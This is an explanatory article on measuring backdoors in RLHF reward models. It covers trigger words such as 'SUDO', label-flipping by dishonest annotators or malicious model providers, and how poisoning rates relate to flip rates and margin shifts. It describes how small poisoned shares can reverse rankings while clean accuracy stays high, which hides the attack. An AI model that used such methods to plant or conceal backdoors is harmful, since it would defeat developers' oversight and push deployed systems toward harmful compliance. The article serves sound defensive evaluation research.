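# Measuring the strength of backdoor attacks on reward models

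## What a backdoor in a reward model is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it on human comparisons so that the number estimates how much people would like the answer, then use it to grade a language model's output during training. A backdoor in a reward model is a deliberately planted fault. The model grades answers sensibly unless its input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or feature. When the trigger is present, the model scores worse answers above better ones. Because training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, the fault can carry over to the system that people use.

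### From human choices to a trained model

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF once made up most of a language model's training after the initial training on raw text. That later stage now also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

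A reward model learns from preference pairs. A language model writes two answers to one prompt, and a person picks the better one by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Each record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but no score.

Scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It ties the probability of a human choice to the difference between two scores:

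P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer to the given prompt, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

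Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the formula gives the human choice a probability of about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the difference would be −1.5, the probability about 0.18, and the loss about 1.70. Training therefore adjusts the model much more for pairs it ranks wrongly than for pairs it already ranks well.

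The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. For example, scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would fit the human choice exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5. A raw score of 2.0 means little by itself, and a trigger that raised both answers' scores equally would not change their ranking. Backdoor measurements therefore use pairs of answers and the reward margin, which is the score of the human-preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one.

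In the last step, the language model under training, known as the policy, writes new answers to prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, scores them. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert describes the reward model's signal as at best a proxy for what developers want.

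Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the policy, replacing the reward model's score with an implicit reward. This reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under a reference model. Poisoned preference pairs can also harm a policy trained this way, although there is no separate reward model to inspect.

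### The backdoor condition

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Label flipping is the narrower case in which the adversary can change only the labels. Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which means that the model performs a behaviour the adversary chose when its input follows a certain pattern, called the trigger. Some papers use "trojan" to mean much the same thing as "backdoor".

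Triggers can take forms other than odd-looking words. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) planted backdoors in reward models with two kinds of trigger, a single word and a whole sentence. Earlier work on language data, surveyed in *GREAT* (2025), also used syntax and style as triggers. *GREAT* studies triggers that generalise to wordings absent from the poisoned data.

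For a reward model, the attacker's usual aim is a reversed ranking. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, write it as two inequalities that must hold together:

- without the trigger, r(prompt, chosen) > r(prompt, rejected)
- with the trigger, r(prompt + trigger, rejected) > r(prompt + trigger, chosen)

"Chosen" and "rejected" refer to the original human labels in both lines, because the trigger changes the scores but not which answer is better. The formal definition in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) requires the human ordering to hold both before and after the alteration. One of its examples asks which US state produces the most peaches. California is the better answer with or without a meaningless word at the end of the question, but adding the word makes the backdoored reward model score Georgia higher.

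The same training loss produces both inequalities. On honest pairs, the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The attacker's pairs contain the trigger and have their labels reversed, so on those pairs the loss falls as the originally rejected answer's score rises above the originally chosen one's. A model that can recognise the trigger can fit both sets of pairs at once.

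The condition applies to one pair at a time, and no real reward model meets it on every pair. Even the unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model of Rando and Tramèr ranked only about 73% of test pairs the way the human annotators did. A pair the model already ranks wrongly fails the first inequality whatever the trigger does. In practice, whether a model has a backdoor therefore depends on shares and averages over many test pairs.

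The location of the trigger also matters. In Rando and Tramèr's version, the trigger is in the prompt, so both answers share it. Shen and colleagues describe a version in which only one answer contains the trigger, and the backdoored model then favours the attacker's target. The two set-ups need slightly different comparisons, because a change to only one answer cannot cancel out of the difference between the two answers' rewards.

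### Faults that resemble a backdoor

Preference data contain plenty of disagreement even without an attacker. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A backdoor differs from this label noise mainly in which examples have odd labels, and less in how many do.

Wrong labels that are scattered at random make a reward model less confident on all prompts, but the same number concentrated on prompts with a trigger can leave its performance on ordinary prompts intact. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B nine times in ten. The best-fitting margin is then log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If careless annotators flip 5% of the labels at random, A wins 86% of the time and the margin drops to about 1.8, so A still ranks above B on every prompt. Suppose instead that the wrong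 labels all fall on prompts that contain one rare word, the trigger, and that every label on those prompts is reversed. The margin stays at 2.2 on ordinary prompts and becomes −2.2 on prompts with the word. This idealised case assumes that the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart and that no honestly labelled pairs contain the word, since those would pull the margin back up.

Poisoning doesn't require a trigger. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who flips a small set of preference labels to promote or demote particular outcomes. In the most extreme case, the best attacks reached a 100% success rate with 0.3% of the data poisoned. The resulting bias is always active on ordinary inputs, and Wu and colleagues treat trojan attacks as a distinct threat model. Because there is no trigger to add, an evaluator couldn't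 find the bias by comparing scores with and without one, and would have to look at how the reward model scores the promoted outcome itself.

Reward hacking involves no attacker and needs no secret word to trigger it. The reward model picks up a spurious correlation from ordinary data, and the policy, trained to score highly, gradually shifts towards answers that exploit it. Length is a familiar example, and Lambert lists length bias among the problems that RLHF can cause.

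A ranking that reverses when text is added does not by itself prove that a reward model has a backdoor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports reversed rankings in reward models that nobody had poisoned, including two strong recent ones from the Skywork series. Some reversals followed a light paraphrase, and others followed a warning appended to the better answer and a reassurance appended to the worse one. Evaluators also need to know how a harmless control string affects the model when it replaces the trigger, and how the trigger affects a reward model with a clean training history.

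### How the attacker gets in

One way to plant a backdoor is to mislabel the training data. Rando and Tramèr assume a dishonest annotator who submits prompts containing the trigger and, when shown two answers, marks the harmful one as better. The annotator cannot write the answers or intervene in the later stage, where the reward model grades the policy's outputs. Rando and Tramèr also assume that developers reuse the same prompts to train the policy and do not check for hostile labels. These assumptions hold for the 2022 Anthropic pipeline that they imitate but may not hold elsewhere.

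Getting such a person into the workforce does not look hard. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could go through crowdsourcing platforms or outsourcing firms, or pay existing annotators. They argue that manual screening cannot reliably catch the poisoned labels, because a hostile preference may look like an unusual but sincere one. Searching for harmful prompts does not help much either, because safety training needs them and the honest part of the dataset is full of them.

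The other route is to train a backdoored reward model, upload it to a public repository, and wait for others to adopt it, without touching the developer's data. *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines an early version of this scenario, in which a malicious provider controls the whole training process and users then fine-tune their own language models with the provider's reward model. Vassilev and colleagues class maliciously constructed third-party models under model poisoning and cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after downstream users fine-tuned the models.

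The two routes pose different measurement problems. A dishonest annotator, or a small group of them, can label only a limited number of pairs, and the developer still has the dataset and can search it. A malicious provider can poison as much of the training data as they like. Anyone who downloads the reward model gets the weights and perhaps a description, but doesn't have the training data or know the trigger.

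### Four meanings of "strength"

Researchers call a backdoor strong for four different reasons, and a backdoor can be strong in one sense while being weak in another.

The simplest measure of a backdoor's strength is how often the trigger flips the reward model's ranking. Evaluators add the trigger to every test pair and compute either the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose order reverses, or the triggered accuracy, which is the share that the model still ranks as the human annotators did.

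A count of reversals doesn't measure how far the scores move. If one pair's margin goes from +0.1 to −0.1 and another's goes from +1.5 to −1.5, each counts as one flip. But in Bradley–Terry terms, the reward model is now roughly indifferent on the first pair, while on the second it gives the human-preferred answer a probability of only 0.18. A third pair's margin might go from +3.0 to +0.2, a much larger change than the first pair's, and not count as a flip. The margin shift, which is the triggered margin minus the original one, measures how far each margin moves.

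The third sense concerns what the trained policy does. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the probability that the final policy produces an undesirable behaviour when given a triggered prompt. In the paper's experiments, that behaviour was complying with a harmful request. This sense matters most to users, and it does not follow from the other two. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs, with no poison at any other stage, gave no meaningful success rate in the policy.

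DPO shows a similar gap even without a separate reward model. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), both language models came to assign the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, yet they produced such answers only part of the time on new prompts. This comparison changes both the prompts, from training to new ones, and the task, from ranking given answers to writing fresh ones, so we cannot tell from it how much each change contributes to the gap.

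The remaining sense of strength is how little poisoned data the attacker needed. A poisoning rate is meaningful only alongside the effect it produced. In Rando and Tramèr's 2023 experiments, poisoning about 0.5% of the preference pairs made the reward model misrank most triggered pairs, but changing the policy with the same attack took about 5%. Papers also calculate the rate from different denominators. When Sanderson and colleagues poison "2%" of their fine-tuning data, they count only the 4,500 examples of refusals in a set of 24,500, so the figure amounts to 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the whole set. The amount of poisoned data hardly matters for a reward model downloaded from a malicious provider, who can poison as much of the data as they like.

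Stealth is separate from all four properties and concerns behaviour without the trigger. For a reward model, the basic check is clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test pairs that it ranks as people did. For a policy, Sanderson and colleagues check how often it complies with harmful prompts that lack the trigger, and whether the scores of ordinary answers have shifted relative to a clean baseline. A reward model that always reversed every ranking would have a triggered accuracy near zero but no stealth, and the first routine test would expose it. An unpoisoned model has perfect stealth but no backdoor. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) observes that the combination of stealth and a backdoor makes these attacks hard to detect. A developer who tests a reward model only on ordinary pairs measures its clean accuracy but not its behaviour when the trigger appears.

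## How often the trigger reverses the ranking

Three measures describe how often a known trigger reverses a reward model's ranking. Clean accuracy (a) is the share of trigger-free test pairs that the model ranks as people did. Triggered accuracy (t) is the same share after the trigger is added, and the flip rate (f) is the share of pairs whose order the trigger reverses.

The drop in accuracy can understate how many rankings the trigger reverses, because reversals that correct a mistake offset reversals that create one. Suppose a model ranks seven of ten pairs as people did. With the trigger, it reverses six of those seven and two of the other three, so its flip rate is 80%. It now ranks three pairs correctly, one that it didn't reverse and two that it corrected, so its accuracy falls by only 40 points, from 70% to 30%.

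### Accuracy at different poisoning rates

Rando and Tramèr measured both accuracies in 2023 for reward models trained on known amounts of poisoned data. They trained the models on only the harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's public preference dataset, in which people judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Hiring annotators would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest one by editing the existing data. In a certain share of the conversations, they added the word "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels of the two answers.

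Rando and Tramèr built their reward models from LLaMA-2 language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each language model on the answers labelled as preferred, including the poisoned ones, and then added a final layer that outputs a single score. The models were therefore trained on text containing the trigger before they learned to rank answers. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned data in this first stage for simplicity, and state that the attack also works if it is left out of that stage.

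The test used about 2,200 held-out pairs, each scored with and without the trigger. Each row of the table describes one 7B model and one 13B model.

| Poisoning rate | 7B clean accuracy | 7B triggered accuracy | 13B clean accuracy | 13B triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
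| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

At one point the paper prints the lowest poisoning rate as 0.05%, with 212 poisoned pairs. This must be a misprint for 0.5%, because the same sentence equates 4,253 pairs with 10%, and 0.05% would be only about 21 pairs. The paper's introduction gives the accuracy at this rate as 44%, which matches the average of the two model sizes, while Rando and Tramèr round it to 40% in their online summary.

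The unpoisoned models in the first row serve as a control. Adding "SUDO" changed their accuracy by 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the word has almost no average effect on a model that wasn't trained on poisoned data. The accuracy tables don't include poisoned models tested with a harmless control string, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to "SUDO" and how much any odd word at the end of a prompt would cause.

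Clean accuracy does not reveal the attack at any poisoning rate. The poisoned 7B models score between 74.0% and 74.6%, slightly above the unpoisoned 7B model, and the poisoned 13B models score within 1.6 points of the unpoisoned 13B model. Rando and Tramèr describe 73% as on par with the best results on this dataset, so these scores would give a developer no reason to worry.

Sampling error is about as large as these differences. With 2,200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a single accuracy is about ±2 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,200) ≈ 0.021, and slightly less for accuracies further from 50%). Two models can differ by up to about 3 points through the choice of test pairs alone. The 7B model's fall from 73.3% to 42.5% is far too large to be explained this way. Its further fall from 28.2% to 27.2%, when the poisoning rate doubles from 5% to 10%, could easily be chance.

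The interval does not account for variation between training runs. Each entry in the table comes from one trained model, and a second run on the same data could give a different accuracy. This variation may explain why the 13B model's triggered accuracy rises from 29.5% at 3% poisoning to 31.4% at 4%, when more poison should strengthen the backdoor and lower it.

Rando and Tramèr found no clear sign that the larger model resists poisoning better, but they compared only two sizes. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of poisoning attacks on language models trained from preferences, also found that larger models were not inherently more resistant. It found a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and the attack's effect, which means that each doubling of the rate adds about the same amount to the effect. The 7B reward models don't follow that pattern. Doubling the rate from 0.5% to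 1% lowered triggered accuracy by 0.2 points, the two doublings from 1% to 4% lowered it by 11.9 points, and doubling it from 5% to 10% lowered it by 1.0 point.

### The choice of poisoned pairs and of trigger

In the experiments above, the poisoned pairs were a random sample. Rando and Tramèr also tested two more selective attackers on the 7B model. One poisoned the most harmful conversations first, as measured by the gap between a clean reward model's scores for the harmless and harmful answers. The other poisoned only conversations about a single topic, such as murder. They evaluated all the models on the same test pairs, which covered every topic.

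| Poisoning rate | Random pairs | Most harmful first | Single topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | not reported |

These are triggered accuracies; clean accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 74.8% throughout. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the selective attacks perform about as well as the random one. The results support this from 4% upwards, where no gap is wider than 2.2 points. At lower rates the gaps are much larger than sampling error, but they follow no consistent order. The random attack is the most effective at 0.5%, the single-topic attack at 1%, and the most-harmful-first attack at 3%. If careful selection helped, it should help most when the attacker can poison only a few pairs, but at 0.5% the selective attacks did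 worse than the random one. Variation between training runs is a plausible explanation, though only repeated runs could confirm it.

The spread at 0.5% matters because Rando and Tramèr say poisoning at this rate can "break models of all sizes". They trained four models with "SUDO" at that rate, including the 13B one, and the triggered accuracies were 42.5%, 45.1%, 49.1% and 54.4%. All four models had lost most or all of their ability to rank triggered pairs, but only the first two were clearly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

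In the single-topic results, the backdoor also spreads beyond the poisoned topic. At 3%, every poisoned conversation concerned one topic, yet the trigger lowered accuracy to 30.2% across the whole test set. This average can still hide differences between topics. The 54.4% accuracy at 0.5% might combine a strong reversal on the poisoned topic with little effect elsewhere, or it might reflect a general loss of signal.

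Rando and Tramèr trained more 7B models with six other strings as triggers: a dollar sign, two jumbles of characters, a phrase describing the harmful intent, a row of question marks and a long made-up name. Clean and triggered accuracy followed similar trends for all six. The exact string seems to matter little, at least when the attacker appends fixed text to the prompt. None of the seven triggers was a topic, a writing style or a change to only one of the answers.

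### Why 42.5% is weak and 27.2% is nearly complete

Backdoor research often uses a success rate that runs from 0 to 1. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) studies language models that learned to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever a secret phrase appears, and a working backdoor in these models has a success rate close to 1.00. Triggered accuracy in a reward model has no such simple scale, so interpreting it requires two reference points.

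If the trigger only scrambled the scores, so that the model ranked each pair at random, triggered accuracy would be 50%. Such a model would be useless on triggered prompts but would not systematically rank the worse answers higher. At 0.5% poisoning, the random attack lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 74.5% without the trigger to 42.5% with it, a fall of 32 points. Scrambling alone could account for 24.5 of those points. The remaining 7.5 are several times the sampling error, so the triggered model does rank the worse answer higher slightly more often than the better one.

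The lower reference point is one minus clean accuracy, because a model that reversed every ranking would be right only on the pairs it had ranked wrong without the trigger. With a clean accuracy of 74.1%, complete reversal would give a triggered accuracy of exactly 25.9% on the same pairs. The model with 10% poisoning reached 27.2%, only 1.3 points higher. This gap means that at least about 29 of the 2,200 pairs kept their order, and it isn't sampling error, because both accuracies come from the same pairs.

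In principle, triggered accuracy could fall below this floor, but the trigger would have to reverse the model's correct rankings and leave its mistakes unchanged. The model would then be better at identifying the human-preferred answer on triggered inputs than on clean ones, while scoring that answer lower. It has no obvious way to learn this from swapped labels, which are the same human judgements, with the same noise, reversed.

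Rando and Tramèr observe that poisoning more than 5% of the data brings diminishing returns. Much of this is because the accuracy of a model at 28.2% can fall by less than 3 more points. They also look at reward margins, because accuracy doesn't capture the full strength of the attack.

Triggered accuracies are also hard to compare between models because the floor depends on clean accuracy. At 5% poisoning, the 7B and 13B models have almost the same triggered accuracy, 28.2% and 28.7%. But the 13B model has higher clean accuracy, so its floor is lower (23.0% against 25.6%) and it is further from complete reversal. On an easier dataset, where a good model agreed with people 95% of the time, the floor would be 5%, and a triggered accuracy of 27% would mean that the trigger had left many rankings unchanged.

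### Estimating the flip rate

Evaluators who have the model can count the flips directly, and they don't even need human labels for that. The published tables contain only accuracies, but a simple assumption connects the two. A triggered ranking is right in two cases: it was right before and did not flip, or it was wrong before and did. If the trigger flips right and wrong rankings equally often, then

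t = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

and solving for f gives

f = (a − t) / (2a − 1)

For the 7B model with 0.5% poisoning, the formula gives a flip rate of (0.745 − 0.425) / 0.490, or about 65%. With 10% poisoning, it gives (0.741 − 0.272) / 0.482, or about 97%. Rando and Tramèr don't calculate flip rates, so the rates in the next table come from applying the formula to their accuracies for random poisoning.

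| Poisoning rate | 7B accuracy under complete reversal | 7B triggered accuracy | 7B estimated flip rate | 13B estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25.5% | 42.5% | 65% | 60% |
| 1% | 25.4% | 42.3% | 66% | 66% |
| 3% | 25.9% | 38.2% | 74% | 89% |
| 4% | 26.0% | 30.4% | 91% | 86% |
| 5% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 27.2% | 97% | 93% |

The natural baseline for a flip rate is 50% rather than zero, because random scores would reverse half of all rankings. A flip rate of 65% is therefore only 15 points above chance. The formula is consistent with this baseline, since t is 50% when f is 50%, whatever the clean accuracy.

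We also can't tell from the estimate how the flips came about. A trigger that reversed 65% of the pairs and left the rest unchanged would have a flip rate of 65%. So would a trigger that reliably reversed 30% of the pairs and randomized the ranking of the other 70%, because half of those, or 35% of all pairs, would be reversed by chance. Both triggers would give the same triggered accuracy, even though the first backdoor works on most prompts and fails on the rest, while the second mostly produces noise.

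Converting accuracy to a flip rate involves dividing by 2a − 1, which is about 0.49 here, so it roughly doubles any sampling error in the accuracy. If the assumption holds, the flip rate at 0.5% poisoning is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and the rate at 10% by about 1.5 points. If a model's clean accuracy were only 55%, the division would multiply errors by ten.

The assumption is a bigger worry than sampling error. Without it, the accuracies give only the difference between the share of pairs that went from right to wrong and the share that went from wrong to right. At 10% poisoning, that difference is 46.9% of all pairs, so the flip rate could be anywhere from 47%, if the trigger flipped none of the wrong rankings, to 99%, if it flipped all of them. At 0.5% poisoning, the range is 32% to 83%. The flip rate is unlikely to be near the bottom of either range, because a trained backdoor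 would then have to leave most of the model's wrong rankings unchanged, but the accuracies can't rule this out.

### Testing only the pairs ranked correctly at first

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* discards every pair that the model ranks wrongly without the trigger, adds the trigger to the rest, and reports the share of rankings that reverse. One of the models it tested was Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 10% poisoning, released online by SPY Lab, the ETH Zurich group behind the 2023 work. Without the trigger, the model ranked 73.9% of 2,312 harmlessness pairs correctly. Adding the trigger reversed 1,580 of those correct rankings, or 92.5%.

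Right and wrong rankings seem to flip at different rates, since equal rates would make this figure match the 97% from the formula. Of every 100 pairs, the model ranks 74 correctly without the trigger. If 92.5% of those flip, between five and six stay right. The reported accuracy with the trigger is 27.2%, so between 21 and 22 of the 26 wrong rankings must have become right, or about 83%. The overall flip rate is then about 90%, which is lower than the formula's estimate. Wrong rankings probably flip less often because many of them are near-ties, which can be ranked either way after any change to the prompt.

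This calculation combines figures from two studies that may have used different test sets. If both groups had flipped 92.5% of the time, triggered accuracy would have been 29.6%, and a small difference in the data or its formatting might explain the 2.4-point gap. Either way, the overall flip rate is between 90% and 93%. The direct count is more reliable than the 97% figure, which depends entirely on assuming that both groups flipped at the same rate.

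Filtering makes results easier to compare across datasets, because complete reversal always gives 100%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tested the poisoned model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the reward model has to prefer a truthful answer to a false one. The trigger reversed 96.9% of the rankings that had been right, more than on the data used to train the backdoor, so the reversal evidently isn't confined to harmful requests. Triggered accuracy alone would make the attack look weaker on TruthfulQA than on harmlessness data, where it was 27.2%, because clean accuracy on TruthfulQA was only 63.6% and even complete reversal would leave 36.4%.

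However, the filter removes about 600 of the 2,312 harmlessness pairs, and the test then counts only reversals from right to wrong. If a harmless word shifts an unpoisoned model's scores at random, some near-ties that were right by luck become wrong, and a similar number of wrong ones become right. Accuracy stays about the same, but the filtered test counts only the first group and so gives a positive reversal rate. Evaluators can correct for this by running the same test on an unpoisoned model and with a control string. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports trigger results only for the poisoned model, so its 92.5% reversal rate has no such baseline. Random shifts couldn't produce a rate that high, because even fully scrambled scores would reverse only about half the pairs, but the baseline would matter for a backdoor with a reversal rate near 60%.

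A high reversal rate also means little without a description of what the evaluator changed. The same study tested its appended warnings and reassurances on Beaver-7B, a safety-trained reward model without a planted backdoor. These phrases reversed 76.0% of the harmlessness pairs that the model had ranked correctly, which is higher than the rate the formula gives for either of Rando and Tramèr's models randomly poisoned at 0.5%. But this test was more permissive, because the phrases pushed the two answers in opposite directions and the evaluators tried up to five pairs of phrases until one worked. The backdoor test used a single fixed trigger word in the prompt, identical for both answers, and tried each pair only once.

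## How far the trigger moves the reward margin

Margins capture what accuracy and flip rates leave out, which is how far the scores move. For a prompt p and two answers that people have labelled "chosen" and "rejected", the three quantities are:

- reward margin: m = r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected)
- triggered margin: m′ = r(p + trigger, chosen) − r(p + trigger, rejected)
- margin shift: m′ − m

A pair's clean margin is its reward margin measured without the trigger. A negative shift from the clean margin means the trigger helped the rejected answer, whether or not the ranking flipped.

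### How to read the margin plot

Rando and Tramèr used margins to measure how confidently a poisoned model misranks triggered pairs. They drew a scatter plot for each model size and poisoning rate, with a dot for every test pair. The horizontal axis shows the clean margin, the vertical axis shows the triggered margin, and the dot's colour shows whether the ranking changed.

The paper's formula for the vertical axis subtracts the chosen answer's score from itself, which would put every dot at zero. The second term is evidently a misprint and should be the rejected answer's score, because the paper says a small value means the harmful answer now scores higher.

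A scatter plot can show each pair's reward margin without the trigger on the horizontal axis and with the trigger on the vertical axis. If both axes keep their true zero points, evaluators can read clean accuracy, triggered accuracy and the flip rate off the plot. The model ranks pairs to the right of the vertical zero line correctly without the trigger, and pairs above the horizontal zero line correctly with it. Flipped pairs lie in the lower right, where a correct ranking became wrong, or in the upper left, where a wrong one became correct. The share of dots in those two corners is the flip rate, and calculating it this way requires no assumptions about how right and wrong rankings behave.

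Rando and Tramèr report that the clean and triggered margins of unpoisoned models have a strong positive correlation because the trigger changes little. As the poisoning rate rises, the pairs with the largest clean margins start to get strongly negative triggered margins. The correlation turns negative and then strengthens, which Rando and Tramèr interpret as a more effective attack. They don't give correlation coefficients, so readers have to judge the trend by eye.

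One reason to expect this pattern is that the simulated attack reverses every label on triggered prompts. In the earlier nine-in-ten example, this changes the best-fitting margin from 2.2 to −2.2. Where people split six to four, the margin changes from 0.4 to −0.4. If a model learned the swapped labels perfectly, every dot would therefore fall on the line m′ = −m, and the correlation would be −1.

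A real attacker might produce a weaker correlation between triggered and clean margins, even with a stronger attack. Rando and Tramèr swapped existing human labels, so their simulated annotator disagrees with itself exactly as often as the honest annotators disagreed with one another. A dishonest annotator who picked the harmful answer every time would push the triggered margin far below zero even on pairs where honest people were split, so the triggered margins would depend less on the clean ones.

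A correlation near zero is ambiguous too. It could mean that the trigger scrambles all the scores, or that it inverts half the margins exactly and leaves the other half unchanged. On the plot, the points form a shapeless cloud in the first case and two crossing lines in the second.

### Three backdoors with the same five pairs

An invented example shows what each measure can miss. A reward model has clean margins of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 on five test pairs, so its clean accuracy is 80%. The trigger affects three versions of this model differently. It flips only the sign of every margin in Model A, subtracts 3.5 from every margin in Model B, and flips the sign of every margin and divides its size by ten in Model C.

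| Clean margin | Model A, with trigger | Model B, with trigger | Model C, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | −4.5 | 0.1 |

The usual measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered accuracy | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Flip rate | 100% | 80% | 100% |
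| Correlation of clean and triggered margins | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Mean triggered margin | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.11 |
| Mean margin shift | −2.2 | −3.5 | −1.21 |

Correlation does not detect the attack on Model B. The trigger makes this model rank all five pairs wrongly, yet the correlation is +1, the same as if the trigger had no effect. This is because the trigger subtracts the same amount from every margin, which moves all the dots down without tilting the line they lie on.

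Something close to Model B could happen when the added text differs between the two answers, as with the warnings and reassurances in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. If each phrase changed the score by the same amount for every answer, every margin would fall equally, and triggered accuracy could then drop below the floor set by complete reversal, as it does for Model B. The model may seem more artificial for a trigger word in the prompt, which would have to harm the human-preferred answer by the same amount every time.

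Models A and C have the same triggered accuracy, flip rate and correlation, but they differ greatly in confidence. On the first pair, Model A's triggered margin is −3, which corresponds to a 95% probability for the wrong answer under the Bradley–Terry formula. Model C's margin is −0.3, which corresponds to only 57%, and it gives both answers nearly equal probability on all five pairs. A backdoor could have such small margins if the trigger also occurred in honestly labelled training pairs. For example, if people prefer one answer 90% of the time, honest labels on about 43% of the triggered pairs would shrink the best-fitting triggered margin from −2.2 to about −0.22.

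The mean margin shift separates the three models, but it makes Model C's backdoor look stronger than it is. Model C's shift of −1.21 is more than half of Model A's. Because the clean margins average 1.1, a trigger that only erased the model's preferences, setting every margin to zero, would already produce a shift of −1.1. Only the remaining −0.11, which is the mean triggered margin, reflects a preference for the wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore report the mean triggered margin next to the shift.

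Shifts in opposite directions also partly cancel in an average. In Model A the five shifts are −6, −4, −2, −1 and +2. The +2 comes from the one pair that the model ranks wrongly without the trigger and correctly with it. A less accurate reward model has more such pairs, so its average shift under exact inversion is smaller.

Rando and Tramèr state that they normalised both axes of their plot, but the caption doesn't include the method. The example also shows why the method matters. If they divided each axis by its own spread, the plots for Models A and C would be identical. If they also subtracted each axis's mean, Model B's dots would fall on the same rising diagonal as an unpoisoned model's, and only the colours would show the flipped rankings. A stronger negative correlation therefore doesn't establish Rando and Tramèr's conclusion that the reward model's confidence in its wrong rankings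 increases with the poisoning rate, though they may well be right. To check it, readers would need the triggered margins in the same units as the clean ones.

### Why margins from different models are not comparable

A constant c that the trigger adds to both answers' scores leaves their ranking unchanged, and it cancels out of the margin too:

m′ = [r(p, chosen) + c] − [r(p, rejected) + c] = m

An evaluator who compared only average scores with and without the trigger could find a large effect that does not affect the ranking.

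The size of a margin shift depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If a developer multiplied all of a model's scores by ten, every margin and every margin shift would be ten times as large, but accuracy, flip rate and correlation would stay the same. A mean shift of −2.2 in one model therefore can't be compared directly with the same shift in another.

The scale of the margin can differ greatly between reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models for social bias. One test used sentences about an occupation that differed only in the pronoun. The average size of the margin per occupation was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B, a ratio of more than 13,000. The gap is far smaller on measures that don't depend on scale. Across all the pairs that contrasted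 a female with a male pronoun, their log-odds correspond to Eurus-RM-7B favouring the female version about 65% of the time and ArmoRM-8B about 51%. They conclude that margins are informative within one model but not across models, and all their cross-model comparisons use measures that depend only on which answer scores higher.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the size of a margin a meaning. A margin of 2.2 stands for a 90% preference, and multiplying a model's margins by ten would make it fit the human choices worse. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that the general form of the Bradley–Terry model leaves one quantity free, a positive factor common to all the items' strengths. Because scores are the logarithms of those strengths, the factor adds the same constant to every score, and the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another to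 get the margin.

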